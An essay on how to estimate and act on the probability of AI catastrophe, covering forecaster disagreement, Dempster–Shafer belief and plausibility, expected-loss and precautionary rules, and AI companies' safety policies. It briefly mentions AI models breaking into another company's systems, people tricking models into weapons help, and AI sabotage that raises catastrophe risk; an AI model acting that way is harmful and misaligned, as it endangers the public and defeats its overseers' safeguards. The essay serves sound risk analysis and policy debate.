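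Scientists estimate how often large asteroids hit Earth from thousands of observed small impacts, and they use data from nuclear tests to help work out how large an impact would ruin the world's harvests. With AI, nobody knows how quickly disasters become rarer as they get bigger. Suppose an AI disaster that kills at least 1,000 people happens every ten years on average. If each tenfold increase in deaths makes disasters a tenth as frequent, one that kills at least a billion would happen every ten million years. If it makes them a third as frequent, one would happen about every 7,000 years. A few years of data on small disasters would not be enough to show which pattern is right, and an AI that harms people deliberately might not follow either.

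There is also no agreed model of how AI would cause extinction. Joe Carlsmith's chain of six steps in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* is one attempt, and it at least lets readers identify which step they reject. Another approach, which *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends, is to start from expert judgement and update it by Bayes' theorem as test results come in. Suppose two experts agree that a certain test result is five times as probable if a catastrophe is coming as it would be otherwise. After seeing that result, an expert who started at 1% should move to 4.8%, and one who started at 0.01% should move to 0.05%. Their estimates still differ almost a hundredfold, despite their agreement about the evidence, because the method doesn't determine what the starting probability should be.

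### Whether a good record would show

Without a model or a record of similar cases, forecasters rely on personal judgement, and their judgements vary widely. Among the AI specialists in the 2022 tournament, the middle half of the estimates for extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasters' track records can't show whom to trust about rare events.

They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who know the true probability of every event they are asked about, with those probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1. F reports them exactly. G does the same but never reports less than 1%, so G overestimates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. For a 95% chance that F gets the better Brier score, each would have to make about a trillion forecasts. With the logarithmic score, each would need about a hundred million.

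Those numbers are so large because F and G forecast different events, so luck can outweigh the small difference between the two forecasters. If they answered the same questions, their scores would differ only on the 1% of events whose probability is below 1%, and about 80,000 questions would be enough with the Brier score. If an organiser could pick out those improbable events in advance, about 800 questions would be enough. Skill with small probabilities can therefore be measured, but it takes many questions. This doesn't answer Narayanan and Kapoor's other objection. An expert at predicting elections has no special authority on alien landings, and someone who is good at judging ordinary rare events may be bad at judging extinction.

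Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect the estimates are too high, because people who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to study it, and people worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Carlsmith admits that the people he discusses these issues with most are "heavily selected for being concerned about them". Narayanan and Kapoor set aside reasons why estimates might be too low, because they think people who want to restrict AI development carry the burden of proof. That may be a fair rule for policy, but it doesn't show whether the estimates are too high or too low.

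Their argument that scoring rules push estimates up is weaker. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to a 0% forecast of an event that then happens, so they think an unsure forecaster will report the high end of a range. Suppose someone thinks the true chance is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million. The best report is the average, about 0.5%, which is near the top of that range. But it is also the right probability for that person to hold, because they think the true chance is as likely as not to be 1%.

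### What remains when nobody gives a number

In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, the research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, gives the most general reply, which is that decision-makers already rely on forecasts, whether or not they state them. Members of Congress who hold a hearing on AI risk assume that the risk is big enough to discuss, but the speakers rarely say how big they think it is. Published figures might all be wrong, but a politician can respond to them by saying "I am much less worried than these people" and explaining why.

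The probability implied by a policy decision can sometimes be calculated. Suppose a safety rule would cost $10 billion and cut the risk of a disaster that would do $100 trillion of damage by a tenth. If p is the probability of the disaster without the rule, the rule is worth its cost when p × 0.1 × $100 trillion is more than $10 billion, which means when p is above 0.1%. A minister who accepts those figures, decides by weighing costs against benefits and rejects the rule has implicitly judged p to be below 0.1%. But a minister might also reject the rule because the government can't justify it to the public. That reason is closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's own position, and it doesn't imply any particular p.

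Narayanan and Kapoor make implicit judgements of their own. When Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist with a p(doom) of 15%, they objected that this was about a thousand times too high for the label, which puts their own threshold near 0.015%. They also write that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk. A reader replied that if the risk is so uncertain, they can't be confident of that either. They want policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asked whether the policies should not also help if it is high. (Whether to act without a reliable number is a further question.)

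### What the figures are for

Harford is less concerned with whether p(doom) figures are accurate than with what people use them for. People make predictions to inform decisions, but also to make small talk, get attention or build a reputation. Roger Babson, an early economic forecaster, did well by advertising the forecasts that had come true. Even an accurate forecast can leave out what planners need to know. Planners at a large maker of mainframe computers once forecast the world's demand for computing power without seriously considering that it might come from laptops and game consoles. Similarly, two officials who agree on a 5% p(doom) might still have no idea what to guard against. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* points out that viewers who hear an investment strategist put the odds of doom at 50/50 on television may mistake a personal credence for a measurement.

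Rough figures can still show where people disagree. When Max Tegmark debated the policy writer Dean Ball, Tegmark put p(doom) above 90% and Ball put it below 0.1%. Even a reader who trusts neither number can see why they wanted different policies. So Harford's doubts apply more to people who only exchange numbers than to people who also ask for the reasons behind them.

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view about forecasts of when AGI will arrive in their review for RAND, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. They point out that nobody can score these forecasts until AGI exists. In an earlier analysis of 95 predictions about AI, experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from predictions that had already failed. Sarma and colleagues treat trends in computing power and investment as robust signals, and particular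 dates as weak ones.

They also consider the objection that AGI isn't a single threshold. A system that outperforms people in 80% of fields could be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what the other 20% involves. They recommend stating the prediction exactly and tracking several abilities separately.

Sarma and colleagues would use forecasts to build scenarios. Military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing how likely it is, and governments could prepare for AGI in the same way. They could also agree in advance on events that would make them reconsider, such as AI automating more than half of AI research. This avoids arguing about whether a risk is 3% or 5%. But planners can't prepare for everything, so they still have to judge probability roughly when they decide which scenarios are "plausible".

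The review adds that a forecast of 20% is little help in judging whether a particular policy would change the risk. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay explains that this is especially awkward for AI because there is no baseline in which people do nothing. People can calculate such a baseline for an asteroid, but with AI they create the danger themselves, and companies make their systems more controllable as part of making them useful. Forecasters can ask what would happen under particular policies, but a single p(doom) combines all those outcomes into one number.

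### Belief and Plausibility

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026), who works at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, suggests asking experts for more than one number. He would keep the question about probability, but also ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

The method comes from Dempster–Shafer theory, which the statisticians Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s. Risk analysts already use it in other fields. *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management* (2026) cites applications to ship collisions, natural disasters, and oil and gas plants.

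If you have seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank, you face two kinds of uncertainty about a roll. You don't know which side will land face up, which is randomness, and you don't know what is on the other three sides, which is ignorance. Lohn thinks that ignorance is the larger part of the uncertainty about AI catastrophes, and that a single probability hides it.

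*Belief* is the share of the evidence that supports a star. Only one side certainly has one, so the Belief is 1/6. *Plausibility* is what remains after removing the evidence against a star. Two sides certainly don't have one, so the Plausibility is 4/6. Lohn writes the whole assessment as a triplet that adds up to 1, with certainty for the event (C), certainty against it (N) and ignorance (I):

[C, N, I] = [1/6, 2/6, 3/6], Belief = C, Plausibility = C + I = 1 − N.

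Plausibility measures the lack of evidence against a claim, though it may look like a degree of possibility. Someone who knows nothing about a subject has the triplet [0, 0, 1] and must give every claim about it a Plausibility of 100%, including the claim that aliens will land next year.

### From a triplet to a probability

To get a probability, Lohn leaves out the ignorance and divides C by C + N. For the die this gives (1/6) / (3/6), or 1/3, which amounts to assuming that the unseen sides have stars as often as the seen ones. One could instead split the ignorance evenly, as the theorist Philippe Smets proposed, and treat each unseen side as equally likely to have a star or be blank. The probability is then 1/6 + ½ × 3/6, or 5/12, and we can't determine from the die which rule to use.

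The choice matters much more when ignorance is large. Lohn applies the triplets to the sceptics and worried experts of the 2023 adversarial collaboration, whose median forecasts began at 0.1% and 25%. Both figures can come from the same Belief:

| Triplet | Belief | Plausibility | Probability by Lohn's rule | Probability by an even split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] | 0.05% | 50.05% | 0.1% | 25.05% |
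| Worried expert [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] | 0.05% | 99.85% | 25% | 49.95% |
| No ignorance [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| No evidence against [0.25, 0, 0.75] | 25% | 100% | 100% | 62.5% |

If the first two triplets were accurate, the groups would agree about the case for catastrophe but disagree about the case against it and about how much anyone knows. Knowing this would let them stop arguing about scenarios of doom and discuss what makes the sceptics feel safe. But nobody asked the participants these questions, and Lohn thinks the reasons they gave during the study point to different Beliefs.

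The table also shows a problem with Lohn's rule, which gives a probability of 100% to anyone with a little evidence for an event and none against it, even if their triplet is [0.001, 0, 0.999]. Under an even split, the 250-fold gap between the sceptic and the worried expert shrinks to a twofold one, though neither has changed their judgements. A claim that triplets had brought two people's probabilities closer would therefore mean little unless it stated the conversion rule.

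Ignorance is also harder to measure for AI than for a die. We know that half of the die's sides are hidden, but nobody knows how many facts bear on the future of AI, so an expert who reports 99.8% ignorance has no count to base that figure on. An audience could also misread the result. A headline saying that an expert considers extinction "99.85% plausible" would probably frighten people more than "25%" does. Lohn expects that large Plausibility figures may encourage "more aggressive policy action", but if most of the figure is ignorance, it gives no information about the danger.

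### Combining two experts

Suppose one expert is 15% certain of a catastrophe and another is 20% certain. Before combining their estimates, an analyst has to decide what the remaining 85% and 80% mean. If both remainders are entirely ignorance, the triplets are [0.15, 0, 0.85] and [0.2, 0, 0.8]. The two experts then support each other, and the combined Belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.8, or 32%.

If the remainders are all certainty *against* a catastrophe, the triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0], and the experts partly conflict. Multiplying the parts gives

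both for: 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03

both against: 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68

conflict: 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.29.

Dempster's rule discards the conflict and divides what is left by 1 − 0.29. Ronald Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, on the view that contradictions between experts show how little is known. Lohn also works out a middle case, in which the analyst considers each expert only 30% reliable and counts the other 70% as ignorance.

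| What the remainder means | Rule | For | Against | Ignorance | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Either | 0.32 | 0 | 0.68 | 1 |
| Certainty against | Dempster | 0.042 | 0.958 | 0 | 0.042 |
| Certainty against | Yager | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Experts 30% reliable | Dempster | 0.078 | 0.419 | 0.503 | 0.58 |
| Experts 30% reliable | Yager | 0.076 | 0.408 | 0.516 | 0.59 |

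The rules give nearly the same results in the last two rows because the unreliable experts hardly conflict. When experts conflict more, Dempster's rule can give misleading results. *Robust Dempster-Shafer Evidence Fusion with Chaos-Conflict Measurement and Historical-Experience Weighting* (2026) calls these "counterintuitive results". In a well-known example by the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, one doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis and another is 99% sure of concussion. Each gives a brain tumour 1%. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and makes the tumour certain, because it is the only diagnosis that both doctors allow. Yager's rule instead leaves the diagnosis almost entirely unknown.

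Combining expert estimates of 15% and 20% into 4.2% may seem odd, but Bayes' theorem gives the same answer if both experts began at 50% and separate evidence moved them down. If both began at 1% and separate evidence moved them up to 15% and 20%, the combined probability is 81%, and the triplets don't include the starting probabilities needed to tell these cases apart.

All these calculations assume that the experts have independent evidence. If ten experts each have the triplet [0.15, 0, 0.85], the combined Belief is 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or 80%, even if they all got their 15% from the same essay. For experts who have read the same material, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, which works like a weighted average. It combines the assessments of the two 30%-reliable experts into about [0.052, 0.248, 0.7], which lies between them. Logarithmic pooling is probably the better choice for AI risk, where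 most experts know the same few arguments.

### Pearl's objections

The computer scientist Judea Pearl raised a more basic problem in *Reasoning with Belief Functions* (1990). A belief function gives the probability that the evidence *proves* a statement, which can be quite different from the probability that the statement is true. An engineer repairing a circuit wants to know how likely it is that a component is faulty, and usually doesn't need to know how likely it is that nothing else could explain the failure.

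Pearl illustrates the difference with a sandwich. Mary has made either ham or turkey, and Peter will toss a fair coin to guess which. If he guesses correctly, Paul wins $1,000. Paul's chance of winning is 50%, whichever sandwich it is. But his *Belief* that he will win is zero, because neither heads nor tails guarantees a win while the filling is unknown. If Paul learns the filling, his Belief rises to 50% whether it is ham or turkey, because one side of the coin would now guarantee a win. Someone who made decisions by Belief might therefore pay to learn the filling, although knowing it can't change the odds.

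Dempster's rule can also remove ignorance without evidence. For example, one of three prisoners is guilty, each with probability 1/3, and the first asks a jailer to name one of the other two who is innocent. The jailer names the second. If the first prisoner is guilty, the jailer could have named either of the others, and nobody knows how the jailer chooses. The probability that the first prisoner is guilty could therefore be anything from 0 to 1/2. Dempster's rule makes both Belief and Plausibility exactly 1/2, even though nobody has learned how the jailer chooses.

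The theory's defenders reply that Belief and Plausibility were never meant as limits on a probability. Shafer (1992) bases them on cases like a partly reliable witness. If a witness who is 80% reliable says a tree fell on a car, you have an 80% Belief that it did. The other 20% isn't evidence that it didn't, since unreliable witnesses can be right by accident. This is a sensible way to treat testimony, but you have to know how reliable the witness is. Nobody has a record of how often AI experts are right about catastrophes, so an analyst who calls them 30% reliable is guessing too.

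Lohn quotes Pearl's concession that belief functions "offer a rich language for describing the evidence gathered". Pearl adds that the methods for combining evidence can't use this richness, and he suggests using Belief to interpret what people say and then returning to ordinary probability. Someone who says "I'm 20% sure" may mean that the evidence supports the claim to degree 0.2. Pearl would translate this as evidence that is 1.25 times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false, since 1/(1 − 0.2) = 1.25. A listener who started with a 1% probability of an AI catastrophe would then raise it only to about 1.25%, not to 20%. If some p(doom) figures are statements of this kind, asking about the evidence separately would reveal it.

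### Probability ranges

A simpler way to show ignorance is to give a range of probabilities. For the die, the chance of a star is between 1/6, if all the unseen sides are blank, and 4/6, if they all have stars. These numbers equal the Belief and the Plausibility, but they have a plain meaning, and ordinary probability theory explains how to update them. For the prisoners, the range correctly stays at 0 to 1/2.

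Ranges can also handle conditional forecasts, which make up much of what people say about AI risk. Suppose an expert thinks a catastrophe by 2100 has a 30% chance if AGI arrives by 2040 and a 1% chance if it doesn't, but has no idea how likely AGI is by 2040. The overall probability is then between 1% and 30%. Pearl shows that belief functions can't reproduce everything such forecasts imply. He considers this a major shortcoming because experts often know what would follow from an event without knowing how likely the event is.

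Ranges can be too wide to be useful. A range of 0.01% to 50% contains both the sceptics' and the worried experts' median forecasts, so both groups could accept it and still want opposite policies. A probability distribution would show which parts of the range are more likely, but Lohn objects that people rarely have grounds for choosing its shape.

Lohn admits that Belief and Plausibility may be less accurate than probabilities, because analysts have had far more practice with probabilities. Belief and Plausibility could be more accurate if it is easier to judge how reliable an expert is than whether the expert's claim is true. No calibration data exist to show which is more accurate. It is also unclear what good calibration would look like, since a Belief of 5% and a Plausibility of 95% would fit almost any outcome. Lohn says that the method should help people think and communicate about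 risk, and that accuracy isn't the main aim.

Researchers could test that without waiting for a catastrophe. They could pair sceptics with worried experts, randomly assign each pair to exchange either probabilities alone or probabilities and triplets, and then check how well each person could explain the other's reasons. Lohn wrote in May 2026 that he had not yet seen Belief and Plausibility explored for AI risk, and no published test seems to have shown that they narrow disagreements about it.

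## When a possibility is reason enough to act

A government that must decide on an AI safety rule this year can't wait for sceptics and worried experts to agree on a probability. Sometimes they don't need to agree, because the rule would be worth having at any probability either side proposes. In other cases, two people who agree on the probability still have good reasons to want opposite policies.

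### The expected-loss rule

Let p be the probability of a disaster if nobody takes a certain precaution, r the share of that risk the precaution removes, L the loss the disaster would cause, and C the cost of the precaution. The precaution is worth its cost when

p × r × L > C.

American courts have used a version of this rule since 1947, when Judge Learned Hand considered whether the owner of a barge that broke loose and sank had been careless to leave it unattended. Hand wrote that an owner is at fault for not taking a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of an accident multiplied by the damage.

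Suppose an AI disaster would do $100 trillion of damage, roughly what the world economy produces in a year. The table applies the rule to three policies with invented costs and effects.

| Policy | Cost | Share of risk removed | Expected saving if p = 0.1% | If p = 1% | If p = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies report serious incidents | $1 billion | 2% | $2 billion | $20 billion | $200 billion |
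| Outsiders test models before release | $20 billion | 10% | $10 billion | $100 billion | $1 trillion |
| Companies pause for several years | $3 trillion | 50% | $50 billion | $500 billion | $5 trillion |

Incident reporting passes at all three probabilities, testing passes at 1% and 10%, and the pause passes only at 10%. Each policy breaks even at a probability of C / (r × L), which is 0.05% for reporting, 0.2% for testing and 6% for the pause. Two people who put the probability at 0.3% and 5% should therefore agree about all three policies, while two people who put it at 5% and 7% should disagree about the pause.

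People who agree on p can also disagree about the other quantities. Suppose two people both put the risk at 10%, but one thinks a pause would remove only a fifth of it because less careful developers would catch up. For that person, the expected saving is $2 trillion, which is less than the pause costs. Someone worried about AI risk can therefore still oppose such a policy. Steven Byrnes, for example, weakly opposed a ban on large training runs.

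A recent exchange about pausing AI concerns the effects of each policy. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed probability of disaster, because the risk depends on what developers and governments choose to do. He wants AI development to slow down but opposes a pause, partly because an authoritarian state might then build powerful AI first. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) replies that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international agreement.

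### Tiny probabilities and unlimited losses

The expected-loss rule puts no upper limit on L. In a thought experiment that Eliezer Yudkowsky named "Pascal's mugging" in 2007, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to kill a vast number of people if you refuse. Suppose you think there is one chance in 10¹⁵ that the threat is real. If the stranger threatens a trillion people, the expected loss is a thousandth of a life, and you can refuse. If the stranger threatens 10²⁰ people, the expected loss is 100,000 lives, and under the rule you should pay. Unless your credence falls at least as fast as the number of victims rises, the stranger can always name a number large enough that you should pay.

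If the possible loss is infinite, any probability above zero makes the expected loss infinite, so a bare possibility would be enough to justify any precaution. But comparing expected losses could no longer guide a choice, because paying the stranger also has some tiny chance of leading to an infinite loss.

One remedy is to ignore every probability below a cut-off. In the 18th century the naturalist Buffon proposed one in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy 56-year-old would die within a day. But the result depends on how people divide up a risk. With a cut-off of one in a million, a regulator would ignore every AI release that carried a one-in-two-million chance of disaster. After 10,000 such releases, the total risk would be about 0.5%.

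Another remedy is to cap the loss. If every loss above ten billion lives counts as ten billion, the stranger gains nothing by naming a bigger number. But someone who accepts the cap must also prefer a 50% chance of losing a trillion lives to a 51% chance of losing ten billion.

The economist Robin Hanson suggested lowering the credence instead. Very few people can be in a position to decide the fate of 10²⁰ others, so a claim that you are one of them should start out extremely improbable. However, a person who really was in that position might then never get enough evidence to believe it.

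The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have shown that every solution has a drawback of this kind. Any way of ranking gambles must do at least one of three things: let a tiny chance of a big enough prize outweigh any sure gain, sometimes refuse a vastly larger prize because its probability is very slightly lower, or rank A above B and B above C without ranking A above C.

Most published estimates of AI risk are too high for this problem to arise. The median sceptic in the 2023 adversarial collaboration gave an existential catastrophe by 2100 a probability of 0.12%. Multiplying that by the eight billion people now alive gives 9.6 million expected deaths. The superforecasters' estimate of a one in a million chance of extinction by 2030 gives about 8,000 expected deaths. The problem returns if someone also counts the trillions of people who might live in the future, or defends a project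 with only a tiny chance of making any difference.

### Rules that need only a credible possibility

Precautionary rules allow a government to act before anyone can estimate p. The best known is in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. It states that when there is a threat of serious or irreversible environmental damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This rule removes an excuse for delay but doesn't require anyone to act. The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists, lawyers and campaigners wrote in 1998, goes further. It calls for precautions whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, and puts the burden of proof on the activity's proponents.

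Even these rules need a standard for which possibilities to take seriously. In 2002 a European Union court upheld a ban on feeding an antibiotic to farm animals, although scientists had not proved that the practice would make human infections harder to treat. The judges held that regulators may act before they have proof, but not on a "purely hypothetical" risk. By that standard, pointing out that the laws of physics allow AI to kill everyone would not be enough. Evidence that AI models have broken into another company's systems would count for more, though a court would still have to decide how much it shows about the risk of a larger disaster.

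The philosopher Stephen Gardiner (2006) set out three conditions under which it makes sense to choose the option with the least bad worst case. People must lack reliable probabilities, the other options must realistically risk unacceptable outcomes, and people must care little about what they could gain beyond the safe option's guaranteed minimum. AI arguably meets the first condition, and worried experts think it meets the second. But anyone who expects AI to cure major diseases cares a great deal about the possible gains, so Gardiner's argument won't persuade them.

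### When the precaution is dangerous too

Cass Sunstein objects to strong precautionary rules on the grounds that there are risks on every side. A worldwide ban on advanced AI might require surveillance that governments never give up, and a pause in one country might hand control of the technology to a dictatorship. A rule against anything that carries a credible possibility of catastrophe would therefore forbid both building AI and banning it.

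A common reply, which Sunstein has developed himself, is to reserve special precautions for irreversible or catastrophic harm. An example shows why irreversibility matters. Suppose a new AI system has a 90% chance of being safe, in which case it brings benefits worth 100. Waiting five years costs 20 and reveals whether the system is safe, so waiting is worth 0.9 × 100 − 20, or 70. The value of releasing it now depends on whether people can undo the damage if it turns out to be dangerous:

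- If they can undo it at a cost of 50, releasing now is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 50, or 85, which is better than waiting.
- If they can't undo it and the loss is 1,000, releasing now is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1,000, or −10, which is much worse than waiting.

The probability of danger is 10% in both cases, so two people who agree on that figure could still disagree about whether to wait. The example assumes that five years of research would settle the question and that nobody else would release a similar system in the meantime.

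Restricting the rule to irreversible harm doesn't fully answer Sunstein's objection, because precautions can also do irreversible harm. If a pause in AI development delayed a cure for a disease, the resulting deaths would be irreversible. A dictatorship that gained control of advanced AI might never lose it. When both options could end in permanent disaster, people have to compare how likely the two disasters are.

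### "Cannot rule out" as a trigger

AI companies have written safety policies that can require safeguards before a danger is established. *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that Anthropic's 2025 policy required stronger safeguards if a model had reached a certain level of dangerous ability, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was far enough below that level. Anthropic had determined that an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was far enough below it. In May 2025 it had not determined this for Claude Opus 4, so it released the model under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards without having established that they were needed.

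These safeguards had a fairly low C and were easy to reverse, so even a small p could justify them. Automatic filters blocked a narrow class of requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. More than 100 security controls protected the model from theft, including limits on how fast data could leave the company's servers. Anthropic reported that the filters needed only moderate extra computing power but might sometimes block legitimate questions. It said it might remove the safeguards if later tests showed they were unnecessary.

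The effect of a trigger also depends on the safeguards it requires. Eight days before the release, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic's reason, given in the change log of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), was that people seeking help with weapons were more likely to get that help by tricking the model than by stealing it.

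OpenAI took a similar approach to biology in July 2025, when it treated its new ChatGPT agent as having "High" biological capability and switched on the matching safeguards without definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm. It did something comparable for hacking in August 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes new safeguards after preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, "may meet" the company's Critical threshold. The new monitoring added about 20% to computing costs, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the threshold, so acting on a possibility had given the company a head start on safeguards it turned out to need.

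Such a trigger works less well as models improve, because dangers become harder to rule out. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would like. If no test can rule out a danger, the trigger applies to every new model and no longer helps tell dangerous models from safe ones.

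Later that month Anthropic rewrote the policy. The new policy, still in force as version 3.4 in early December 2026, combines possibility with probability. For example, once it is "plausible" that a developer's AI systems could carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely, the developer should make a "strong argument" that the systems will not do so. Anthropic must also explain in regular reports whether the benefits of its models justify the risks.

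However, the full standard is only a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic promises to delay development until it can make such an argument only in certain situations, such as when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It reasons that if one careful company paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. In the expected-loss rule, r might therefore be small or even negative for a pause by one company. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* concludes that being honest about such limits is better than keeping promises the company wouldn't follow, but warns that other companies might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

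Anthropic still takes precautions against risks it has not established. In September 2026 it judged that its newest model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop *novel* biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) states that the company held this view "with some uncertainty" and kept the previous model's biological safeguards. On 30 November the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

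### Laws that ask how likely

The European Union's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Companies can show they comply with the Act's rules for general-purpose models by following a code of practice published in July 2025. For the most advanced models, the code requires them to estimate the probability and severity of each large-scale risk, compare the result with criteria they set in advance, and proceed only if the risk is acceptable.

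The code is less exact than this suggests. A company can express its estimate as a range of percentages and a sum in euros, but it can also use words such as "unlikely", which mean very different things to different readers. The code also endorses precaution when the scientific data don't allow a complete assessment.

American law has used several standards of likelihood. In 1976 a federal appeals court upheld limits on lead in petrol, reasoning that a small chance of great harm can endanger the public as much as a large chance of lesser harm. Four years later the Supreme Court struck down a strict limit on benzene, which causes leukaemia, because the regulator had not shown that the existing limit left workers facing a "significant" risk. The lead opinion said that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water clearly isn't significant, but that a one-in-a-thousand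 chance of dying from breathing petrol vapour might well be. California's 2025 law on advanced AI applies to any "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident, but it doesn't attach a percentage to "material".

A rule that requires safeguards whenever a danger cannot be ruled out will sometimes impose them on harmless models. Relying on risk estimates instead will sometimes let dangerous models through, because companies usually estimate the risks of their own products and have a financial reason to find them low. Which mistake is worse depends on how burdensome the safeguards are. Filtering questions about weapons is a small enough burden to justify on a possibility, but few governments would order a pause of several years on that basis.

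### Acting without a forecast of superintelligence

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue for preparing society for advanced AI without assuming that superintelligence will arrive. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but think its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. They criticise people who assume that superintelligence will overcome every obstacle, among whom they count many AI executives and some of the industry's strongest critics. They also criticise people who want to protect existing institutions from any disruption.

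Kapoor and colleagues' main example is medicine. AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years. They want to ask how regulators could make trials faster and more efficient, rather than stop at that observation as a defender of the status quo might.

They apply the same approach to danger. Because they expect powerful models to remain widely available, they don't think society can rely on aligning the models or keeping them out of the wrong hands. They call resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected defence against AI risks. Suppose it costs $10 billion to give hospitals and power companies reliable backup systems, and there is a 10% chance of an AI-assisted cyberattack that would do $500 billion of damage. If the backups would prevent a quarter of that damage, the expected saving is $12.5 billion, so they are worth buying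 even for someone who puts the probability of extinction at zero.

This argument still relies on forecasts. Someone has to estimate the chance of the cyberattack, although past attacks provide some evidence. Their view that institutions will slow AI's effects is also a forecast. They plan to check it in part by regularly testing whether AI can carry out open-ended research by itself, which would be an early sign of AI rapidly improving AI. In their first results, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents produced.

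Lifland's reply to Amodei also works as a reply to them, though he didn't write it as one. He starts with how small the risk ought to be and works out what it would take to reduce it to that level. He doesn't believe researchers are only a year or two from knowing, with high confidence, how to align superintelligent AI. If he is right and such AI is close, backup systems for hospitals would do little to prevent the worst outcome, and governments would have to consider much more expensive measures.

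The probability matters a great deal for those measures. With the invented figures for a pause, someone who puts the risk at 1% should expect a net loss of $2.5 trillion, while someone who puts it at 20% should expect a net gain of $7 trillion. Both could support incident reporting, outside testing and backup systems, but they can't settle their disagreement about the pause without discussing how likely the catastrophe is.
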